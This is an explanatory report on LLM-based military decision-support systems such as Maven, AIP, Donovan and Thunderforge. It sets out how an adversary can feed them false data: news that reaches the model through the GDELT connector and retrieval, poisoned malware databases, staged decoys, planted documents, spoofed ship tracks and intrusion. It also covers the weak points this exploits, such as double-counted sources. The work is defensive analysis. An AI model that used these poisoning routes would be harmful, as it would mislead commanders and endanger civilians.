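# Adversary-supplied data in military decision-support systems built on language models

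## What military decision-support systems built on language models do

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that gathers data, assesses a situation and proposes options, while a human formally decides. Armed forces use these systems mostly to find and rank targets, and increasingly for supply and planning. Since 2023, companies have been building large language models (LLMs) into them. An LLM, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained on text to predict and generate text. Headquarters use LLMs to summarise intelligence and draft options.

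Automated help with the use of force predates large language models (LLMs). In the 1980s the US military fielded the air defence systems Patriot and Aegis, whose rule-based programs could engage incoming missiles on their own once an operator switched that mode on. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and some Chinese experiments among the newer systems. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. Palantir also sells the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects LLMs to an organisation's private data. Scale AI sells a comparable product, Donovan, and leads Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for planning staffs.

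Military decision-support systems built on language models all depend on data from sources that an adversary can also reach. In some of these sources, the adversary can write, transmit or stage whatever it likes.

### The building, and the terms

In an invented case, a headquarters wants to know whether a two-storey building on the edge of a town is an enemy command post, and what to do about it. The staff cannot see inside, but they have drone video of vehicles and an antenna in the yard, a log of radio signals from the area, a report from an informant, some residents' social media posts, and several thousand pages of older reports on the enemy brigade that holds the town.

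All of this is threat intelligence, which is information about an adversary's identity, means, intentions and activity. The staff may also suspect that a hacking group works from the building. Records of that group's tools and the traces it leaves on other people's networks are cyber threat intelligence (CTI), which civilian security companies also produce and trade.

An LLM can condense this material into a page of prose. Given a stretch of text, it predicts which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The text it starts from, called the prompt, contains the officer's question and any documents the software has added. The answer can be fluent but false, either because a document in the prompt was wrong or because the model filled a gap with something plausible, an error engineers call hallucination.

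Many current LLMs accept pictures, but in published descriptions of military systems, a separate object-detection model finds the vehicles in the drone video. Such models are trained on labelled images to mark tanks, trucks or antennas, and armed forces used them for years before LLMs arrived. A trick that fools an image detector, such as a decoy, may not fool a model that processes text, and vice versa.

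Several thousand pages are too many to put into every prompt. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store and gives the model the best matches along with the question. Typically, the software has already split the documents into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things have similar lists. It converts the question too, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and pastes them into the prompt. When the staff asks about the building, the model may receive ten passages out of many thousands. Its answer then depends on those ten and on what it learned in training.

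An agent is a language model that takes several steps to complete a task, choosing itself which searches to run and which software tools to use. Asked the question about the building, an agent might search the old reports, find a mention of a courier's vehicle, query the drone detections for that vehicle, check the radio log and then write an answer. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) describes agents that parse doctrinal manuals, draft operational plans and combine several sources of intelligence, with humans still in the loop but issuing commands faster.

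To answer the second half of the headquarters' question, what to do, a military staff gives the commander several alternative plans, called courses of action (COAs). For the building, there might be three. The artillery could destroy it, which is a kinetic action, the use of physical force. Specialists could jam its radios or break into its network, which is an informational action, an action on data, networks or beliefs. Or the drone could watch for another day. Having several plans lets the commander compare their risks, but staffs prepare them under time pressure, which is why this step attracts automation. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system for developing courses of action.

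### Six functions

The literature offers no single clean definition of an AI-DSS, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco admit. Their own proposal is that such a system performs all six of these functions:

| Function | What the software does | Example from the CSET brief |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds, in near real time, and connects them in one knowledge base | Sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports and orders, but also social media feeds and purchased data |
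| Generate | Produces insights fitted to one user's role | For a corps artillery officer: likely threats, their priority, and the units best able to engage them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer arranges a screen around one assigned task |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow a decision | Maven, upon human approval, transfers target data and fire orders to artillery units |
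| Share | Passes all or part of the knowledge base to other authorised users | Automated summaries, filtered by classification |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | A link to the system by which the Army and Marine Corps control artillery |

Nothing in the list requires an LLM. An LLM fits most naturally under "generate" and in the summaries under "share", while object detection supplies some of what the system ingests. In the building example, ingestion would put the informant's report, the residents' posts and the drone detections into one knowledge base. Generation would produce a phrase such as "probable command post" and the three options. If the commander chose artillery, automation would turn that choice into a fire order without anyone retyping the coordinates.

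Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco treat social media and other material pulled from the internet as ordinary input for these systems. They also describe a cycle in which more data makes the tools more useful, which leads staffs to want more data. The number of sources therefore tends to grow, giving outsiders more places to add material.

### Palantir's demonstration of AIP

Palantir published a video on 25 April 2023, the date given in SAN's *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks*, that shows how an LLM could sit in the middle of such a process. The scenario is fictional. Three written accounts of it, VICE's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars*, AI News (2023) and *Battlefield Chat*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, together give this sequence:

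1. AIP alerts an operator responsible for eastern Europe that military equipment has gathered in a field 30 kilometres from friendly forces. The operator asks for details. AIP displays satellite imagery, and an object-detection model, not an LLM, locates an enemy tank.
2. The operator asks which enemy units are in the region. Here the LLM does its first real work, and the answer is a likely unit formation. It is an estimate from connected data; no sensor has observed the whole unit.
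3. The operator requests new imagery at a resolution of one metre or better. AIP sends an MQ-9 Reaper drone, and in its pictures the operator identifies a T-80, a Soviet-designed tank.
4. The operator asks for three courses of action. The LLM offers an attack by an F-16 fighter, long-range artillery, or an infantry team with Javelin anti-tank missiles.
5. AIP passes the options up the chain of command, and the commander approves the infantry. This is the human decision to use force.
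6. The system generates a plan with a route to the tank. The operator also asks how many Javelins the chosen team has.
7. The operator has jammers assigned to the enemy's communications, and the LLM summarises the whole plan.

The accounts differ slightly about the jamming. In *Battlefield Chat*, the commander orders an electronic warfare specialist to carry it out. AI News gives a typed request to assign jammers to each "validated" target, and VICE describes the jamming as automated. None of the accounts makes clear whether the LLM or ordinary mapping software worked out the route.

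In this scenario, a person looks at the satellite image and then the drone's pictures to see whether a tank is there. None of the accounts mentions anyone checking the estimate of the enemy unit, which the LLM wrote. AI News reports that every answer in AIP links back to the underlying records, so the operator could have checked the estimate, and that administrators can limit which data the LLM reaches and what it may do. VICE complained that the human does little more than ask the chatbot what to do and approve its actions.

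The video is limited evidence because it documents a workflow that a vendor wanted to sell and does not measure how often the answers are right. It showed Flan-T5 XL, Dolly-v2-12b and a version of GPT-NeoX-20B, which have 3, 12 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and are weak by the standards of late 2026. The concern in *Battlefield Chat* that such models fail at basic arithmetic is therefore dated, but the sequence of steps remains current. NDTV's *US military could use AI chatbots for war planning, Palantir demo suggests* relays a *Wired* investigation of more recent Palantir demonstrations that use Anthropic's model Claude. These demonstrations begin with the same steps: unusual enemy activity appears in radar or satellite imagery, an alert reaches an analyst, and the analyst questions a chatbot.

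### Donovan: from reports to options

In May 2023, Scale AI introduced Donovan and announced its first military user, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which was to run it on a classified network. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*, Donovan would ingest more than 100,000 pages of live data: orders, situation reports and intelligence reports. For crisis planning, it would also take in open-source data on possible conflict areas. People would rate the model's answers, and Scale AI would use the ratings to keep adjusting the model.

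Scale AI's *Donovan*, the company's product page as of late 2026, includes a sample screen that shows the middle of the process, a typical case of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A connector fetches records from GDELT, a public database of world events that software compiles from news reports. A search step picks relevant records out of the knowledge base. A "reranker", usually a second model that scores each match against the question more carefully, filters them. The remaining records go to Llama 3.3, an LLM with 70 billion parameters, which has a standing instruction that it is a military intelligence analyst and must always cite sources. The sample answer reports escalating activity in a region and three flash points.

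If the headquarters had set up Donovan this way, its question about the building would go through the same steps. The informant's report would reach the LLM only if the search step ranked it high enough. A news item about the town could come through GDELT and appear next to it in the prompt.

*Integrated AI*, an essay on a commentator's website, describes a separate demonstration from early 2023 in which Donovan generates options for action. An operator asks Donovan to show ships in the Taiwan Strait that depart from their usual pattern. Someone is jamming synthetic aperture radar, which produces images, and Donovan generates three courses of action. One sends a P-3 Orion patrol aircraft past the area and another uses underwater assets. Both are ways to gather more information, so a course of action need not be an attack.

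The point at which a human approves is harder to identify in Donovan than in AIP. The user asks a question, and the software displays an answer with the steps and sources behind it. The unit decides what happens between that screen and a commander's order. Another sample screen compares two models and lists a "hallucination rate" of 0.14 for the better one, but does not describe the test. The number is probably a placeholder, and treating it as a measurement of the fielded product would be a mistake.

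The page also calls Donovan's agents "Super Intelligence (SI) Agents". This term reflects the Pentagon's current vocabulary, not the agents' ability. The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 but left its mission and existing programmes unchanged (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026).

### Thunderforge: agents that wargame the plan

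In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge. Microsoft supplies language models, and the defence company Anduril supplies its data-sharing software, Lattice. The first users are the staffs of Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters responsible for any war with China or Russia.

DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) lists what the software should do. It should summarise large volumes of information, identify patterns in it, draft plans and orders, and then wargame the courses of action automatically and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. Wargaming here means testing a plan against a simulated enemy. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* predicted that the LLMs would do two of these jobs, extracting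 details from masses of reports and drafting plans for officers to review.

Thunderforge adds AI agents. DIU's announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, says they simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". Several agents examine a plan from the viewpoints of different military domains and flag weaknesses the human planners may have missed. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, in an *IEEE Spectrum* article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, says the aim is to move the operator from being "in the loop", managing one process closely, to being "on the loop", judging the options the agents produce. A human still gives approval, but later in the process, and each approval covers more machine work.

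In the same article, DIU's programme lead, Bryce Goodman, warned that an LLM may present a convincing plan that on inspection sends a warship through Australia. A simulation that includes a map would presumably catch that error. It would help less if the building had been misidentified, because a wargame of the artillery strike assumes that the building is a command post and tests only whether the strike would succeed.

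There is evidence that these systems have been used in exercises. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Bob Stephenson, an official at Indo-Pacific Command, said his command was using an LLM to assess courses of action. He also said that Thunderforge would join the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. The *IEEE Spectrum* extract confirms a test in June.

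The evidence for faster planning is weaker. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups, and attributes the result to independent testing by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". Scale AI advertises the same figure in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an eBook it paid to place on a defence news site. The figure remains a vendor's claim until the testing organisation and its method are public. The eBook also describes automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking) and adversarial manipulation as risks for commanders to manage.

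### How things stood in late 2026

Maven has the most documented operational use of these systems. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began with image recognition for drone video. The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the present system in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well, but by 2022 had made it central to its targeting. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that Maven was expected to have thousands of users at five commands under a new 2024 contract. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report 20,000 active users in 2025.

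In 2026, the year of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, the number of people using Maven rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon official James Mazol gave these figures at a conference covered by Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, lists the data the platform combines: object detections from drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply status.

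These figures count people with access to a large platform, and only some of them choose targets. The 100,000 includes any budget officer with a Maven account. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. The Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

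The Pentagon is also making Maven permanent. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered it to become a program of record, a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Vincent, writing about the Marine Corps three weeks after that deadline, did not say whether this had happened. Palantir's contract for Maven has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

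The language models in these systems have changed. In July 2025 the Pentagon engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic then insisted on contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon demanded that the models be available for "all lawful purposes", designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and began to replace its models. The two sides are in court. On 10 September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that Maven had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users now work with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI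 workloads off Anthropic by October*).

By Michael's account, LLMs are in operational use inside Maven and no longer only in vendors' videos, but he did not say which tasks they perform. The faster strikes on Iran that officials credit to Maven may therefore be due largely to image recognition and better connections between databases. Michael also called it a mistake to have relied on a single model and wants several, chosen by mission, in a field where the leading model changes every month. A test of how one named model handles a deceptive document may therefore describe a model that the military has already replaced.

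Agents are spreading more unevenly. The Pentagon's Agent Network project aims to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to AI.mil, and Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, covered a tool with the aim stated in that title. These are only aims, and Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, found that some early results had not lived up to the hype. One unnamed official complained in September of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide chatbot service, although the Navy has published a photograph of sailors being trained to do so at Pearl Harbor in July.

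There is little public information about Donovan's current use. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its agreement with Scale AI from $100 million to $500 million, eight months after the first award. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) and Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) both reported the increase, but further details come only from the company. Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, names parts of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps as customers and says that the products are available on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks. But Donovan is only one of four offerings under the agreement, which also include a platform for training image-recognition models, and the $500 million is a maximum that the military may never spend. Harris does not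 give the number of Donovan users or name any operation in which a commander relied on it.

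## How an adversary's data reaches the system

The enemy brigade in the town can influence every source that the headquarters has on the two-storey building, from the drone video to the residents' posts, without touching the headquarters' software. Some sources take far more effort to influence than others. Anyone with a phone can write a post, while a false antenna has to be obtained and carried into the yard.

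The table sorts a system's inputs by what the enemy has to do to affect them.

| What the enemy does | Typical inputs | Access needed | What the LLM finally reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | News, social media, open CTI feeds | An internet connection, sometimes a free account | The text itself, or a database record that software made from it |
| Stage | Decoys, vehicle movements, radio traffic meant for interception | People and equipment where the other side's sensors are looking | An object label with coordinates, or a transcript |
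| Spoof | Ship, aircraft and satellite-navigation signals | A transmitter within range of a receiver | An identity, a position and a speed |
| Plant | Documents left for capture, double agents | Contact with the other side's troops or intelligence officers | A translated document, or an officer's report of what the agent said |
| Break in | Partner networks, contractors, databases | A stolen password or a flaw in the software | A record that looks like every other record from that source |

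An LLM usually receives staged or spoofed evidence only after other software has converted the picture or signal into a line of text. The conversion can remove details that might have exposed the deception.

### News and the GDELT connector

Data from the public internet can reach Donovan, Scale AI's military planning tool, through a connector that the company advertises. The connector imports records from GDELT, a database of world events. GDELT's software monitors print, broadcast and web news in more than 100 languages and updates its records every 15 minutes.

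Suppose the enemy brigade wants the town to look important and gets a local news site to report that a general visited. GDELT's software picks up the article and converts it into a record of who did what, where and when, with a link to the source. No editor confirms that the visit took place. Donovan's connector then copies the record into a knowledge base, and from there it can reach the LLM alongside the military's own material. In Scale AI's sample screen, the knowledge base also holds Pentagon policy documents and a database of theatre operations.

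To get data into GDELT, the enemy needs only a website that GDELT monitors, or a story that such a site will repeat. GDELT converts articles into coded fields, which removes clues that a reader might have noticed, such as clumsy prose or a site that is two weeks old, although an analyst can still follow the link. The conversion also limits the attacker. If the connector passes on only the coded fields, the article's wording never reaches the LLM, and one record may have little effect on an answer based on hundreds. If a system copies whole posts or articles, however, the LLM receives the attacker's exact words.

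### A shared malware database

Cyber threat intelligence has a similar weakness, because some of the main services depend on uploads from strangers. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) describes VirusTotal, which analyses files and web addresses with more than 80 antivirus engines and other tools and produces a report on each. Another platform, MISP, lets organisations exchange the technical traces of attacks. According to *DCM* (2023), Belgian Defence and NATO are among those who have developed it since 2011, and it stores records in a structured format so that detection systems can use them automatically.

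The security company McAfee investigated a case in which someone manipulated VirusTotal's collection. Its researchers noticed an unusual rise in one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had arrived within a short time. They contained identical text strings, their code was 74 to 98% alike, and they all had the same compile time, which is when the finished file was built. The researchers concluded that somebody had used an automatic code-rewriting tool to turn one original file into many variants.

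Several antivirus vendors began to classify the variants as ransomware, although most of the variants would not run. *added VirusTotal case-study*, a write-up crediting McAfee's Christiaan Beek, reports that the variants also contaminated the data used to train machine-learning models to recognise this family. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, published its record of the case on 31 March 2023, after the uploads had taken place.

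This evidence comes from civilian cybersecurity, and the known damage was limited to wrong labels and a spoiled dataset. But the attacker needed only the ability to upload files. If the headquarters had linked that ransomware to the hacking group in the building, its LLM could have reported a surge in the group's activity, making a cyber operation against the building look more urgent.

Attackers could also make harmless software look dangerous. In laboratory work, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues added small malicious patterns to legitimate files, and antivirus engines labelled the files as harmful. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) describes a cruder, hypothetical attack called "Denial-of-Intelligence", in which an attacker floods a sharing platform with bogus reports to hide the first victim's genuine warning while using the same weakness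 against others.

Some civilian developers are now removing the human check that might catch such errors. In June 2026, VirusTotal (2026) presented two experimental plug-ins that give its results directly to AI agents, so that the results "become part of their decisions, not something a human checks afterwards". The plug-ins are community projects, not official products.

### Staged scenes and planted papers

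Much of the data these systems take in comes from the enemy's own behaviour, and enemy forces can choose what they let others see. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the vast majority of the data feeding American military AI platforms concerns enemy forces, and too little concerns the society around them.

To stage a command post, the brigade could park two trucks and raise an antenna beside an empty house, then have radio operators read from a script. The object-detection model would correctly identify two trucks and an antenna, and the radio log would be accurate too. The error would arise only when the LLM combined these observations and wrote "probable command post". Better object detection would not prevent this error, though it would help against a decoy such as an inflatable tank.

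Planting takes longer, because the enemy must first make the other side believe it obtained the material by luck or skill. In 1943 British intelligence put false invasion plans on a corpse and let it wash up in Spain, where German agents obtained copies. A modern army would probably scan and translate such papers, and the LLM would read them as a captured document. It would read a double agent's lies in an intelligence officer's written report. Both texts would carry the authority of an official report, and the LLM could not question the agent or examine the paper.

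Little public evidence shows how these old methods work against LLMs. In a Lawfare podcast, Shane Reeves and Robert Lawless of West Point discussed a "deception arms race" on battlefields full of sensors, but they described a trend and did not test any system.

### Warships that were somewhere else

Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions. Coastal stations and satellites pick up the broadcasts, and companies combine them into worldwide maps. When an operator asked Donovan for ships behaving unusually in the Taiwan Strait during the 2023 demonstration, such data would have been the natural source.

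False ship positions have several causes, according to Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst at Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth, which both monitor activity at sea (Euronews, 2021). Some AIS units consistently give wrong coordinates, which put ships in the Himalayas. Some ships receive manipulated GPS signals and unknowingly broadcast the wrong position. Someone can simulate an entire voyage and insert it into the data. A crew can also lie about its own position. Global Fishing Watch found that in late February 2023 four tankers broadcast false tracks in the Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away.

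The largest documented case involving warships came to light after nine Swedish naval vessels appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021. The Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, Bergman reports that the false tracks shared a pattern in the parts of their AIS messages other than the position. He searched a global database for that pattern and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 vessels, most of them American and European warships, between 27 August 2020 and 15 July 2021.

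Bergman compared the reported positions of 15 of these vessels, from seven countries, with satellite images taken at the same time. The images showed no ship at the reported position when the pattern was present, but always showed one when the same vessels had normal tracks. False tracks put the 283-metre aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships about 20 miles off Ireland, where the satellite image showed none of them.

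On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen sailing from Odessa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but witnesses and a live webcam confirmed that both ships were still docked in Odessa. On 23 June the Defender did sail through the disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. As far as anyone knows, the false track did not cause that confrontation. Bergman worries that a similar track, on a day when the ship was not broadcasting its real position, could have shown it much closer to shore and served as a pretext for an attack.

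Nobody has publicly established how the false warships got into the data, and Bergman told the BBC that he did not know. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *UK Warship victim of Russian Cyberattack* (2021) quotes the engineer Todd Humphreys, who says it is easy to fake the Defender's signal and broadcast it. Bergman found that a receiver in Gdynia had picked up a position near Kiel, more than 300 miles away, which would fit a broadcast because a transmitter near Gdynia could send any position. But the false positions came through many coastal stations and never through a satellite, which makes it more likely that someone inserted them after reception. Organisers of simulated sailing races had already done this by feeding invented yachts into a public site that accepts data from contributors.

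This uncertainty matters for defence because the navy must check its receivers if the enemy used a transmitter, but that check is useless if the enemy uploaded the data. Public AIS sites also pass their data to other providers and subscription services, so two subscriptions that appear to confirm each other may both contain copies of one false track. An LLM that receives only a ship's name, position and speed lacks the rest of the AIS message, where Bergman found the evidence of forgery.

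### Breaking in

An enemy that breaks into a database can add material, as with the other routes, but can also change or delete true records, such as the old report that identifies the building as a school. An altered record then reaches the LLM under the name of a trusted ally or contractor.

Intrusion demands more skill than the other routes, and a defender who discovers it may distrust everything the adversary touched. Closer links between allies give an adversary more places to break in. CSET's *Coalition Operations* finds that AI decision-support systems are in some cases changing how allied coalitions function, and that the main obstacles to their adoption are political or bureaucratic. As allies overcome those obstacles, they will depend more on the security of their weakest member.

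### Do classified networks solve the problem?

Armed forces often run these systems on classified networks, some of which are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet. Scale AI offers Donovan on both classified and air-gapped networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks, according to a Just Security article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

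Isolation gives some protection. An outsider cannot query the system and use its answers to refine a deception. If malicious text does get in, there is no direct connection for sending secrets out. But an intelligence system needs new intelligence, so people and machines keep bringing in outside reports. For instance, the live data that Scale AI advertised for Donovan in 2023 went into a system on a classified network.

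Military networks inspect the data they import. In *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, Blake describes separate "high side" networks for secrets and "low side" networks for routine information, with products called cross-domain solutions between them. These products enforce the correct data format, restrict values to accepted ranges and log what passes. Blake, who is chief architect at Owl Cyber Defense, a vendor of such products, recommends them as a defence against data poisoning.

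The false ship tracks suggest that such checks would catch only some false data. A rule about acceptable positions could reject a ship in the Utah desert, where faulty AIS data has placed ships. The false track of HMS Queen Elizabeth would pass, because it had valid coordinates in open sea and the identity of a real ship. A well-formed news record about a general's visit that never happened would also pass. The checks test whether a report has the right format, and only other evidence can show whether it is true.

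Isolating a system from the internet can make evidence against a false report harder to reach. A webcam on the open internet showed that the Defender's reported voyage was false, but an analyst on an air-gapped network would need a second computer to view it. Isolation also does not stop an enemy from testing false reports in advance on a private copy of the model. Anyone can download Llama 3.3, the model in Donovan's sample screen, although the enemy would have to guess the rest of the set-up.

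The LLM itself also comes from outside and was trained on text that others could influence. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute warned that adversaries could easily manipulate commercial models in military use (Defense One, 2024). Classified networks therefore make it harder to break in but leave the other four routes largely open.

### Data as a military target

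Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target*, published by Lawfare on 19 November, that the rise of AI analysis based on large amounts of data opens the way to data corruption as a military strategy, since false data can mislead an enemy's commanders. They think this could also have profound implications for how civilians use data. Besides the United States, they note, Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI-DSSs for work that ranges from logistics to disinformation and cyber operations, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Each of these countries therefore has a reason to corrupt other countries' data, and its own data is a worthwhile target.

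*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from the Lieber Institute, a West Point institute on the law of war, urges the United States to covertly poison the training data of adversaries' AI systems. It also accepts that the United States must expect similar operations against its own surveillance, targeting and logistics systems.

Civilians would also be affected because they use the same data. Scientists use AIS records to monitor fishing and its effects on the environment, and a false warship inserted to deceive a navy contaminates those records too. Bergman notes that the false tracks do not directly interfere with collision avoidance at sea but may weaken trust in AIS. Another Lieber Institute post, *Year Ahead 2026*, compares data poisoning with sabotaging an armoured vehicle's fuel. The bad fuel does its damage soon and harms few civilians, whereas poisoned data may do its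 damage much later, and nobody can confine the harm to the military when civilians use the same dataset. The post argues that the law of sabotage fits such cases badly.

ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that when armed forces put data and models in commercial clouds, an enemy can more plausibly treat those data centres as military objectives, along with any civilian services that run in them.

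Responsibility for the resulting deaths is also unsettled. If the brigade's deception led the headquarters to shell a house full of civilians, the headquarters would have fired based on what the brigade chose to show it. Kwik proposes in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack* that legal responsibility should pass to whoever created the deception if the harm was foreseeable.

### The public record of real attacks

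No public report appears to document a case in which an adversary's data changed a military LLM's advice. The false warships and the manipulated malware samples were real incidents that affected the kinds of data such systems use, but no published account links either to an LLM's recommendation to a commander. A July opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) said it was unclear whether the Pentagon had already encountered poisoned AI in its own systems. It also noted that civilian researchers had repeatedly found hostile content in the training data of widely used models.

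The lack of public reports of such attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. A military that discovered one would probably classify it, and the attacker would want to keep a working method secret. The victim might not realize it had been attacked, since a staff that shells an empty house may blame the mistake on poor intelligence. LLMs have also been in operational use for only a short time. For now, estimates of how easily false data changes their advice have to come from experiments.

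## False reports that the model takes as true

A false report can mislead an AI decision-support system without containing a hidden command, as long as it is believable. Armies deceived each other with false reports long before computers, and the Allies did it on a large scale in 1944 to protect the Normandy landings. They created a largely fictitious army group in south-east England under General George Patton and let German intelligence find it through dummy landing craft, radio traffic and messages from double agents. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings, waiting for Patton to cross. The Germans thought the intercepts and the agents were separate sources that agreed, but Allied planners had coordinated all of them.

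Intelligence staffs guard against false reports by grading the source and the report separately. NATO forces give the source a letter, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, and the report a number, from 1 for information that independent sources confirm to 5 for improbable. F and 6 mean that the staff cannot judge. A wild rumour from an informant with a good record might get B5, so that the record does not make the rumour seem more credible. A stranger's post that fits everything else the staff knows might get F2.

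The top grade for a report depends on the other sources being independent, and the Germans misjudged this. Newsrooms have a similar two-source rule, and *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) points out that the rule requires two independent sources, not two publications.

### The building in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much independence is worth. Suppose the staff starts with a 10% chance that the two-storey building is a command post, which means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each incoming report is four times likelier if the site is a command post than if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that factor, the likelihood ratio:

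new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the site is a command post ÷ chance of the report if it is not)

One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. A second independent report raises them to 16 to 9 (64%), and a third raises them to 64 to 9 (about 88%).

Reports are independent here if, once the truth about the building is fixed, the arrival of one does not change the chance that another arrives. Drone video and an informant's account can be independent if the enemy controls neither. Three copies of the informant's account are not independent, because the second and third add no evidence to the first. Together they multiply the odds by four only once, so the probability stays at 31%.

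If the enemy would plant a report whether or not the building is a command post, the report is equally likely in both cases. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that the building is a command post stays at 10%, however detailed the report is.

Real cases often fall between these extremes:

| What the staff receives | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a command post |
|---|---|---|
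| Three independent reports | 64 | 88% |
| One informant's account, relayed by three interpreters who each make some mistakes of their own | about 9 | 50% |
| Three copies of one report | 4 | 31% |
| One report, with a 30% chance that the enemy would plant it either way | about 2 | 18% |
| One report that the enemy would certainly plant either way | 1 | 10% |
| One report that is twice as likely at an empty decoy | 0.5 | 5% |

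The rows with interpreters and with a possible plant assume that a genuine report points to a command post 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there is not. The row with interpreters also assumes that the errors in the three versions have a correlation of 0.3. That row follows a model from *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), in which a source may be wrong and each report of what it said may add a further error.

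The last row describes a competent enemy, who hides the antenna at a real command post and displays one at a decoy. An obvious antenna can therefore be evidence that the site is not a command post.

A source's silence can also count as evidence. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes a method in which a language model interprets each source and a formula combines the results. The formula adds log odds and gives less weight to sources that depend on each other. The total falls when a source doesn't mention something it could be expected to mention. If the informant walks past the building every day and has never mentioned an antenna, the staff should count that as evidence against there being one.

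The inputs are the weak point of this calculation. Nobody has measured the factor of four for a building like this one, and the 30% chance of a plant is a guess about the enemy's intentions. But the calculation does show that the guess about where the three documents came from matters most, because the probability ranges from 10% to 88% depending on their source. What a commander should do at each probability also depends on who might be inside the building.

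### How a summary hides a shared origin

Suppose the brigade feeds the informant a story that a general visits the building at night. The informant tells the headquarters and also a cousin, who posts it online. A local news site repeats the post, and the story enters GDELT. When an officer asks about the building, the search step may return the informant's report, the post and the GDELT record. The LLM might then write, "Human, social media and press reporting indicate visits by senior officers." The summary lists three real kinds of reporting, but they all repeat the same false story. If a higher headquarters summarises this summary, the list may shrink to "multiple sources".

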